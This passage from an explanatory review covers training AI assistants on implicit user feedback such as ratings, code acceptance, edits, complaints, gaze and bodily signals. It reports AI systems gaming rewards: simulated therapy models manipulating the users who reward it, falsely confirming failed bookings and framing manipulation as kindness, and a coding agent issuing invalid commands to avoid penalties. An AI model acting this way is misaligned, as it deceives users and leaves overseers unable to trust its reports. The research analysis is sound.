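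Severe cases of all three kinds of risk were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline for each kind of risk.

In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the assistant had written or coached, then came back upset that they had sent them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears comes too early to reflect this regret. A later rating wouldn't always help, because most of the roughly 50 users who had acted on false beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or confronting people, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

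These findings are correlations, and the tool measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so their approval may reflect a real wish to hand over decisions. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Developers therefore can't assume that a second reward signal will offset this weakness in users' ratings.

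### Who rates and who stays silent

Everyone in the experiments by Cheng's team had to give a rating. In real products only a small minority of users give one, and they may differ from other users in what they use the assistant for, how they feel about it and what they want from it.

Suppose an assistant gives 90,000 answers about spreadsheets and 10,000 to people who are talking to it for company. If spreadsheet users rate 0.1% of their answers and people talking for company rate 2%, the first group gives 90 ratings and the second gives 200. The second group then receives 10% of the answers but gives 69% of the ratings, so a reward model trained on them will mostly learn what pleases people who want company. If the assistant responds to spreadsheet users in the same manner, they will get warmth they didn't ask for.

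The developer can correct the mix by weighting each rating by the number of answers it represents. In this example, a spreadsheet rating would count for 1,000 answers and a rating from a companionship chat for 50. But the correction assumes that spreadsheet users who rate answers are like those who don't. If only very pleased or very angry users leave ratings, weighting can't recover the views of those who found the answer adequate.

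Developers also have to decide how to treat answers that users don't rate. Thumbs datasets normally omit these answers, so the reward model learns what separates answers users praised from answers they complained about. Meta counted unrated answers as 0, so P[Love] learned in part which answers prompt users to react at all.

The group of raters can also change over time. In the rated conversations from Claude.ai, the share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. New Claude models came out around then, but *Who's in Charge?* doesn't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters. A developer who retrains on each month's ratings likewise can't tell from the ratings alone whether users want something different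 or different users are rating.

### Learning which users reward manipulation

A model can also learn to treat some raters differently from others. In 2024 therapy simulations by Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to encourage harmful wishes only in clients who rewarded it for doing so, even when those clients were just 2% of users.

An assistant earns the most reward by giving each user the kind of response that user approves of. If 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and 2 approve of encouragement, an assistant that always gives sound advice earns 98 good ratings, and one that always encourages earns 2. Only an assistant that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100. Sound advice for everyone earns nearly as much, but in the simulations training went on to pick up the last few ratings.

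Williams's team started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and almost always behaved well in these conversations. They let it talk to the simulated users, labelled its answers with the users' thumbs ratings, updated the model and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model could identify which users to target from various cues, and the results held when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from ratings that could be gamed.

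Two remedies worked poorly. The team first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy model remained harmful but scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. The team then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm, but it also changed how models manipulated users. In the travel-booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

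The team also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. When the model encouraged a harmful wish, it nearly always justified doing so by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer who read only the stated reasons could have mistaken the manipulation for kindness.

These simulations involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues note that repeating them with actual users would be costly and ethically difficult. They claim only that some people would plausibly reward such answers, not that most would. These users might want comfort, judge an answer too soon, be unable to see some of what the assistant did, or deliberately try to corrupt it.

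Paid annotators have some of these weaknesses too, but the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A user's rating comes from the person in the conversation. The model has that user's messages in its input and may also have their earlier chats. The details that let an assistant adapt to a user's needs can therefore also help it predict what they will reward.

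## What users do with an answer: accepting, copying, editing and replying

Many users who never rate an answer still accept a line of code, copy a paragraph, rewrite a draft, or reply to say what went wrong. Turning each of these actions into a reward is hard.

### Accepting a line of code

Coding assistants are the clearest case, because a code editor can record what programmers accept, change and delete. Cursor's AI code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains Tab on users' reactions.

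In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, then showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold reflects a judgement that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless interruptions. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

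Each training step needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

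### Why acceptance rate alone was a poor target

GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub, explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A tool that only closes brackets might have 60% of its suggestions accepted and save two keystrokes each time, an average of 1.2 per suggestion. A tool that proposes 80-character lines and has 25% of them accepted saves an average of 20 per suggestion, despite its much lower acceptance rate.

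Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, from a rival vendor, points out that a tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. A tool that made one suggestion a day, only when the next character was obvious, would have an acceptance rate close to 100%. Cursor's reward avoids this problem because it isn't a rate. Holding back a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives up an expected reward of 0.15.

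GitHub added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and don't later delete. Its new model scored 20% higher on that measure and 12% higher on acceptance rate. Devin proposes a related measure, characters per opportunity, and claims that a vendor can't raise it much by taking shortcuts, but GitHub's experience gives reason to doubt this. An early version of its model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overlong completions padded with comments, which the computer ignores. Programmers may well leave harmless comments in, so padding could raise any character count. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

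### Reinforcement learning on live coding sessions

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method to train Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their sessions, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model and tests it before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor can simulate Composer's computer fairly well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on real users' reactions avoids the need to simulate them.

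Cursor doesn't describe the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. When the company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no baseline rates or margins of error for these figures. If the reward includes the same measures, these gains are weaker evidence of a better model than gains on an independent measure would be, because the model was trained to produce them.

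Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. One was to issue invalid commands to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer received no penalty for them. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

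The second problem, which was harder to recognise, was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases the model gamed the signal by changing which situations the developer measured.

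Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming riskier but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate a model that cheats. They treat each attempt to game the reward as a bug report, and say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. A developer can't assume that it does. Users will notice an assistant that stops editing, but a security hole in code that otherwise works may draw no complaints and change none of the numbers Cursor tracks.

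### What a developer can learn from an edit

Users often edit an answer before using it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit can supply three kinds of label. If a user shortens a draft email, the developer can train the assistant to imitate the shorter version. The developer can also pair the two versions, mark the user's as preferred, and train on the pair with a method such as DPO. Or the developer can count the changes and train the assistant to write drafts that need fewer.

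Training an assistant to imitate a user's edited answer works badly if the user fixed only the worst faults, because the assistant also learns the faults that remain. Training it to prefer the edited answer to the original requires only that the edit was an improvement. The theory behind this second method assumes that the rates at which users change one version into another match how often an ideal assistant would write each version. For example, if an ideal assistant would write version B three times as often as version A, users must turn A into B three times as often as they turn B into A. Edits then follow the same formula as annotators' choices between two answers.

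Counting the changes a user makes gives every draft a label, but it ignores how much each change matters. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes one word and may keep someone from missing a meeting, while making a greeting more formal can change ten. An untouched draft has a count of 0 whether the user sent it or gave up on it, so the developer needs another record to tell which happened.

Misra and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of label, plus one that combined imitation and pairing. A program then tried these models during use and increasingly chose the one whose answers needed the fewest edits. This worked better than relying on any single kind of label across a range of tests with simulated users.

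### When a satisfied user does nothing

A copied answer probably pleased the user, but an answer that nobody copied may have pleased the user too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* expresses this as a product:

copied = liked × acts

Each term is 0 or 1, and "acts" is 1 if the user would copy this kind of answer when she liked it. She therefore copies the answer only if both terms are 1. If she doesn't copy it, she may have disliked it, had no use for a copy, or both.

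The table shows how this can mislead a reward model. In its example, tenants ask an assistant how to get their heating repaired. Half get a draft letter to the landlord, and the other half get an explanation of their rights and whom to call.

| | Draft letter | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Liked | 600 | 800 |
| Share of liked answers that users copy | 50% | 5% |
| Copied | 300 | 40 |
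| Liked but not copied | 300 | 760 |
| Reward if no copy counts as dislike | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Tenants prefer the explanation, but the reward model scores the letter more than seven times as high. An assistant trained on this reward would write letters for everyone. Ten times as much data would not change either score, because the error is systematic.

Users liked 43% of the 700 uncopied letters and 79% of the 960 uncopied explanations, so a developer can't correct for this by assuming that a fixed share of uncopied answers were liked. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators together, one for the chance that a user likes an answer and one for the chance that she acts. For each uncopied answer, it uses the current estimates to calculate how likely it is that the user disliked the answer or liked it but didn't copy it. If it correctly estimated the two chances as 80% and 5% for the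 explanations, it would count each uncopied explanation as 79% liked. Averaging these with the 40 copied explanations, which count as fully liked, gives the true figure of 80%.

This is mathematically guaranteed to remove the bias only if those probabilities are right, and a developer can't work them out from copies alone. There would be 300 copies if 60% of tenants liked the letter and half of those copied it, but also if 30% liked it and all of them copied it. The developer could find out which is closer to the truth by asking a sample of users who copied nothing whether they liked the answer.

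The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public collections of rated answers, hiding the ratings and simulating which satisfied users would act. On one of them, UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's predictions explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, while a reward model that treated every missing reaction as dislike explained 15%. On the other two, the figures were 31% against 12% and 79% against 55%. The advantage was largest when only one in ten satisfied users acted, and small when nine in ten did. Language models trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on safety tests.

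These results show that the correction can work when its assumptions hold. However, no real user copied anything in the experiments. The method also assumes that every copy means approval, but people sometimes copy an answer to show a colleague that it's wrong or to check it with a search engine.

### Complaints in the next message

In conversation, the user's next message is often more informative than whether they copied the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative replies into four categories: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the later ones, and little of it was positive.

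A developer with millions of conversations needs a model to find the messages that contain feedback, which adds more errors. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of these messages, and 39% of those it flagged were not feedback.

Praise is also a poor reward because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. This is partly because some users thank an assistant for answering a request it should have refused. Others use praise to coax it into harmful tasks.

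To see whether complaints help in training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. It wrote one set after seeing the complaint and another after seeing only the original request. They then trained two small models on the new answers. With data from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, including the complaint raised one model's score on a test of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9, but lowered its score on WildBench, a test built from longer and harder user requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. The second model's WildBench score dropped even more. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

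Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the assistant shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of negative feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

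They nevertheless argue that researchers have underrated complaints because automated judges miss the improvements that complaints produce. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. A stronger Gemini model then judged the pairs in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Judges seemed to favor changes of style.

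This is good evidence that complaining about an answer helps a model fix that answer. The measure of success is somewhat generous, because it is based on whether the revision addressed the complaint, and only one version was written with the complaint available. In real conversations, that measure also agreed only weakly with human checks. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted known errors in good answers, and complaints helped there too. Even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the feedback, so their results aren't a reason to discount the losses on WildBench.

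### Learning from dissatisfaction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use complaints more simply, mainly to identify answers to avoid. In about 89,000 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%, so a method that learns from dissatisfaction has more than twice as much data as one that learns from satisfaction.

DRIFT first trains the model on 491 conversations in which a revised answer turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. For each remaining complaint, the answer the user complained about becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The current model writes the preferred answer after seeing the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to do better. After DPO training on these pairs, the updated model writes new preferred answers for the next round.

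Two rounds of DRIFT training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Training with SPIN instead, which uses answers that satisfied users as the preferred half of each pair, lowered the score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, DRIFT raised the win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%. Correcting for answer length shrank the gain from 9 points to 3, so much of it probably came from longer answers.

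DRIFT does not check that the new answer is better than the old one, and the team's experiments suggest that the content of the complaint matters little. DRIFT worked almost as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. It also produced similar gains on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores replace real users' complaints. The complaint seems useful mostly for finding weak answers, and the model learns from the contrast between those answers and its new ones.

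Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make more use of what the user wrote. In one of their examples, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for YES or NO only. The method then has the same model calculate how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had known about the objection. The reward for each word is

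log(probability knowing the reply ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of a word falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its reward is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. This method needs no separate reward model and no label for whether the user was pleased.

The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, though mostly by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved a good deal on one test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. The team couldn't use about 6,000 other conversations in the original collection because the user never wrote a second message. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted the first time, so this method, like DRIFT, learns least from answers that succeed immediately.

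### What happens after the user moves on

All these actions reflect what the user believed at the time. Cursor usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a function that mishandles leap years can work for three years before anyone notices the mistake. Measuring how long code survives catches mistakes that programmers find and remove. It also rewards code that nobody runs, but not a temporary check that a programmer deletes after use. GitHub runs its models' suggestions against existing tests before release, which catches some failures that acceptance would miss, but only where someone has written a suitable test.

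Copied advice is harder to follow up because the assistant's records end when the user copies it. A tenant may copy a letter the assistant wrote, send it to her landlord, and learn two weeks later that it cites a law that doesn't apply to her.

Training can make this worse, because an error that users can't see gets the same reward as a correct answer, as happened with the false booking confirmations in the simulations by Williams's team. To find such errors, a developer has to record later events, such as a failed test or a reversed change, or ask users again after they have acted on the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give an example of an easily missed error, in which a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lacks the condition that limits it to them. Copying the command gives it a positive label before the user runs it and deletes every account.

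## Mouse movement, gaze, facial expression and bodily arousal

A user who doesn't rate, copy or reply to an answer may still move the cursor, skip or reread lines, frown, or stop reading partway. A developer could in principle record these reactions for nearly every answer, but would then have to work out what they mean.

### Watching people compare two answers

Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse and gaze data can train assistants. They recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chose a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles that most people would have heard of but not know much about, then asked at least three questions. In the main part of the study, two widely used models answered side by side, and the worker had to pick the better answer before continuing, which produced 695 comparisons.

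About ten times a second, the website recorded the cursor's position and an estimate of where the worker was looking, made from the worker's own webcam after a short calibration. The workers had consented, but the team warns that results like theirs could encourage companies to track people who haven't.

From each recording, the team calculated how long the worker spent on each answer, how far she read, and where she was looking at different points in the session. They made the same calculations for the cursor. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features and the lengths of the question and answers. Reading time was among the most useful features, because workers tended to spend longer on the answer they liked. They also tended to read further into it.

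Reward models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same pairs without training on them, was right 53% of the time. The answers came from strong models and covered unfamiliar topics, so they rarely contained mistakes that these workers would notice. Adding mouse and gaze features raised the reward models' accuracy to 64%.

That figure is probably too high. The team used all the data to pick the 50 most useful features from a longer list, then tested the forest on parts of the same data. Some features will match the workers' choices by luck, and this procedure favors those features in the test too. With the full list, accuracy was 61%. If the errors were random, training on labels that are 61% right would take about 60% more data than training on labels that are 64% right. Also, 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the forest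 may have learned the habits of a small group.

Mouse features were slightly more useful than gaze features. The forest was right 61% of the time without mouse features and 63% without gaze features. This is partly because long answers didn't fit in their box on the website, so workers had to move the cursor there and scroll, which showed roughly how far they had read. With short answers, cursor and eye movements were only weakly linked, and the forest relied much more on gaze. A developer whose users read on phones, or on a page that shows the whole answer at once, would have to collect new data and fit a new model.

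### Better predictions, smaller gains

The team then used these predictions as training labels. For each pair, a forest not trained on that pair predicted which answer the worker had preferred. The team first trained eight small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate all the collected answers, then trained them on the predicted preferences using the version of DPO that allows for wrong labels. Before and after the preference training, GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers to 300 other questions on a scale out of ten.

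| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Average gain in marks | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 | 5 of 8 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 | 5 of 8 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 | 8 of 8 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 | 6 of 8 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 | 6 of 8 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly more accurate but nearly halved the improvement in the trained models. A developer who compared the reward models only on accuracy would have chosen the one that produced less improvement.

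Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest with gaze features had fitted noise in the webcam data. On short answers, the two sets of labels produced almost the same gain, about 0.2 marks. On medium and long answers, the mouse labels produced gains of around 0.4 marks, while the labels that also used gaze produced gains of 0.13 and 0.23.

Another possible explanation is that accuracy counts every pair equally, while the training method gives more weight to guesses the forest is confident about. If gaze improved a few low-confidence guesses but made the forest confidently wrong on other pairs, accuracy could rise while the most influential labels got worse. The study doesn't test this. The weighting also helps explain the poor result for the workers' own choices. Those came without any measure of confidence, so the team had to use ordinary DPO, and the last row of the table isn't a fair comparison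 with the others.

The difference between 0.35 and 0.19 is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The gain is also modest, from an average mark of 4.84 to 5.19. Larger models might respond differently.

To check the AI judge, the team asked people to compare the answers that one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 30 questions before and after training. When the model was trained on mouse and gaze labels, people preferred the new answer in 50% of judgements and the old one in 37%. When it was trained on text-only labels, they preferred the new answer in 29% and the old one in 47%. Agreement among people was not very high, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The check left out the mouse-only labels, so the most surprising result rests entirely on GPT-4.1-mini's judgements.

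### When there is only one answer

In another part of the study, workers saw one answer at a time, as users of most assistants do, and scored it from 1 to 5. The mouse and gaze features explained only about 5% of the variation in these scores. Some workers were more generous than others, and most hardly changed their scores within a session. The features were better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 63% accuracy. They are therefore more useful for comparing one person's reactions to two answers than for grading a single answer.

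Unlike P[Love], which needs only the text, the forest also needs a recording of someone reading the answer. The developer would therefore have to show a user each new answer produced in training before the forest could score it.

### Predicting gaze from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes GazeReward, a method that uses predicted gaze instead of recording each reader. A separate model, trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading ordinary English, predicts how long a typical person would look at each word. The reward model receives these predictions along with the text. This raised its accuracy from about 66% to between 70% and 71.5% on OASST1, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked the answers, and from about 54% to as much as 62% on another collection, HelpSteer2.

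These are useful gains in predicting preferences, but they aren't evidence about what readers' eyes reveal, because the gaze predictor uses the same text as the reward model and can't add anything about the person reading. It could still help by marking words that tend to slow people down, which the reward model might not learn from a small data set. The baseline reward models received no extra input, so the comparison doesn't show whether other word-level information, such as word rarity, would have helped as much. The baselines were also weak. They scored between 41% and 51% on RewardBench, a standard test of paired answers where guessing would give about 50%. GazeReward raised the scores to around 60%.

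Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, made the predicted gaze more lifelike. Readers of English take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee's team therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. A neighbour at a distance of k words (strictly, word fragments) gets the weight

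e^(−k² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, with separate values for left and right. The reward model learned both values during training. In the most accurate setting they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right, so a word two places to the right got 85% of the weight of the central word, and a word two places to the left only 4%. The method therefore arrived at the same lopsided pattern as human readers without having it built in.

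Accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68–69% to about 75% when the gaze features were placed alongside the text, but by only about two points when they were added directly to it. The original method's results had varied a lot between training runs when the features were alongside the text, so some of the larger gain may come from steadier training.

Neither team trained an assistant with its reward model. Given Chang's results, this is a serious gap, because a few extra points of reward model accuracy don't guarantee a better assistant.

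### Does a longer look mean approval?

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated eye tracker in a laboratory to record 24 people reading assistants' answers. The participants read two answers to each question, one after the other, rated both and chose the better one. They spent more time per word on answers that OASST1's original annotators had rejected than on those the annotators had preferred, and their eyes stopped more often on the words of the rejected answers.

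This seems to contradict Chang's study, in which people spent longer on the answers they liked. Both can be true, because the preferred answers in OASST-ETC were longer. Suppose a good answer has 100 words and the reader spends 0.50 seconds on each, while a poor one has 70 words and takes 0.55 seconds per word. The reader then spends 50 seconds on the good answer and 38.5 on the poor one, even though the poor one was harder to read. If two developers used the same recordings, one rewarding total time would favour longer answers, while one penalising time per word would favour easier words.

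The effects in OASST-ETC were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, so reading time is weak evidence about any single answer. The preference labels came from the original data set, so the effects link one group's eye movements to another group's preferences. The team repeated the analysis with eye movements predicted by one of GazeReward's two gaze predictors, and most of the differences were weaker. For answers on which all three of a group's readers had agreed, the real recordings showed clear differences, but the predicted ones showed none distinguishable from chance. This makes it less likely that GazeReward works by reproducing how people read good and bad answers.

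Eye movements reveal more when people choose between things they can see at the same time. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people make a total of 1,800 choices, each between two AI-generated images. For most of each trial, people divided their attention about evenly. In the last second their eyes moved towards the image they were about to pick, and at the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The last place they looked predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. The other gaze features alone predicted it with 68% accuracy, even though people looked at the chosen image for only 0.17 seconds longer on average.

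The last look predicts the choice so well because it is almost part of the choice, so it isn't much help when a user reads one answer and never chooses. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's gaze influenced their preferences as well as reflecting them.

The study suggests that a safer use of gaze is to check the quality of ordinary labels. People switched their gaze between the two images 0.38 times a second when they felt unsure, compared with 0.31 when they felt confident. The number of switches distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could give less weight to choices that followed a lot of switching. The assistant would still learn from what people chose, so it would have no direct incentive to attract their gaze.

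### What the body measures

Skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size change with arousal, meaning how activated the body is. To measure skin conductance, a device passes a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, and the nerves that control the sweat glands there belong to the system that prepares the body for action. The OASST-ETC team recorded skin conductance as well as gaze.

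The response typically begins one to three seconds after its cause. Someone reading 240 words a minute will have read another 4 to 12 words by then, so it is hard to link a response to a particular phrase. Other responses may also overlap with it before it fades.

Heart rate is easier to collect because many people wear a watch that records it, but it changes with movement, breathing, posture and coffee. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but they respond most strongly to light, so switching to a dark background can change their size more than anything the assistant writes. Readings also differ between people and set-ups. In OASST-ETC, the average pupil size for groups of three readers ranged from 12 to 18 pixels. A developer would therefore have to compare each person's readings with their own baseline under the same conditions.

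A bigger problem is that even a perfect measurement of arousal would show only that a message mattered to the user, not whether she was glad to get it. Psychologists distinguish arousal from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Suppose an assistant that reads a user's email tells her that she has won £1,000, and her palms sweat and her heart speeds up. Much the same would happen if it told her that somebody had taken £1,000 from her account. A user who is quietly satisfied with a clear answer may also show no more arousal than one who is bored.

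More recordings of the same kind won't supply the valence, so the developer has to get it from another source, such as a rating or knowledge of what the situation means. McDuff and Kapoor (2018) took the second approach in *Visceral Machines*. They trained a reward on people's pulse measurements and used it to help a program learn to drive in a simulator. The program learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. In driving, a strong bodily reaction usually warns of danger, so the researchers could reasonably treat it as something to avoid. A horror game designer might want the same reaction. An assistant might discuss a diagnosis with one user and write a thriller with another, so its developer couldn't decide in advance whether arousal should raise or lower the reward.

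### What faces and voices add

A face can give some indication of whether a reaction is positive or negative, which a sweating palm cannot. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people as they watched a computer agent perform a task imperfectly. They trained a neural network to rank events in the task from good to bad based on the viewers' faces. They then used viewers' live reactions to improve the agent. The network could also rate the movements of a robot it had not been trained on.

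This is evidence that facial reactions can work as a reward, but the conditions were favourable because the viewers were watching events unfold and the researchers could compare their expressions with the task's own rewards. Someone reading an explanation of pension rules may show only concentration, which can look like annoyance. People also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, or because an assistant has made a ridiculous mistake. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) cites a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues on the challenges of inferring emotion from facial movements.

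Even if every smile meant approval, smiles would be a biased signal in the same way as copying an answer. People smile far more often at a joke they like than at a tax answer they like, so a reward for smiles would favour jokes even if users were happier with the tax answers.

The tutoring work uses faces in another way. Its title describes a system that takes the learner's expression into account in the prompt, the text the model works from. A tutor that receives "the student looks confused" can explain the last step again. The developer doesn't need to reward the model for producing any particular expression, so this creates no direct incentive to make students smile. There is still some risk if the same tutor is trained on students' ratings. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models used background details to work out which users would reward manipulation, and a live view of the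 user's face could supply more such clues.

A voice assistant could use tone of voice in the same two ways, as information for the next reply or as a reward. Rewarding a happy voice would probably have effects like those of rewarding Meta's hearts, which users also gave for warmth. One reply that P[Love] scored highly ended "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." An assistant rewarded when users sound cheerful might well add similar lines to its answers to practical questions, such as one about train times.

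### How a model could raise these signals

Experiments show that a language model can change how people's eyes move. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used a gaze predictor to steer a model's choice of words. They then tested the texts on native and non-native English speakers with an eye tracker. Depending on the setting, the texts became easier or harder to read, as measured by reading times and by how difficult people said they were. Most of the change came from features that affect how readers process individual words.

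The researchers suggest using this for simpler texts and language teaching. But if an assistant can lengthen reading time by choosing harder words, a reward for reading time could teach it to do so. The table lists this and other shortcuts a model might learn, all of which are predictions.

| What the developer rewards | What the model might learn to do |
|---|---|
| More time looking at the answer | Write longer answers with unusual words and tangled sentences |
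| Less time per word | Use short, familiar words and drop qualifications that slow the reader down |
| Reading or scrolling to the end | Hold back the conclusion until the last line, or add blank space |
| Looking at a recommended option | Put that option where people look first, in bold or next to a picture |
| Higher skin conductance or heart rate | Open with alarming claims, or hint at bad news and delay it |
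| Lower heart rate | Reassure the user and leave out a warning she needs |
| Wider pupils | Choose dark images and backgrounds, or make the text hard to follow |
| Smiles or a cheerful voice | Add jokes, compliments and affectionate goodbyes |

In Chang's experiment, the models' answers were about 11% shorter after training on mouse labels, whereas the table predicts longer answers. But each model trained only once, on a fixed set of answers written by other models, so the training data didn't show how users moved the mouse when reading that model's own answers. The risk should grow if a developer repeatedly collects new recordings and retrains the model, as Cursor does with code edits, because each round could reinforce any layout that kept people scrolling.

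Predicted gaze carries a different risk, because a reward model like GazeReward's scores answers that nobody has read. It might give a high score to an odd string of words that would only puzzle a person. To catch this, the developer would have to show people some of the highest-scoring answers and ask which they preferred.

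## How well brain recordings reveal what users prefer

Heart rate, gaze and facial expression can change with exercise, light and politeness as well as with preference, so some researchers propose training AI models on brain recordings instead. So far they have run small experiments, in which they use a decoder to try to infer from a recording whether someone is satisfied with a picture, a text or a machine's behaviour.

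### The case for brain data

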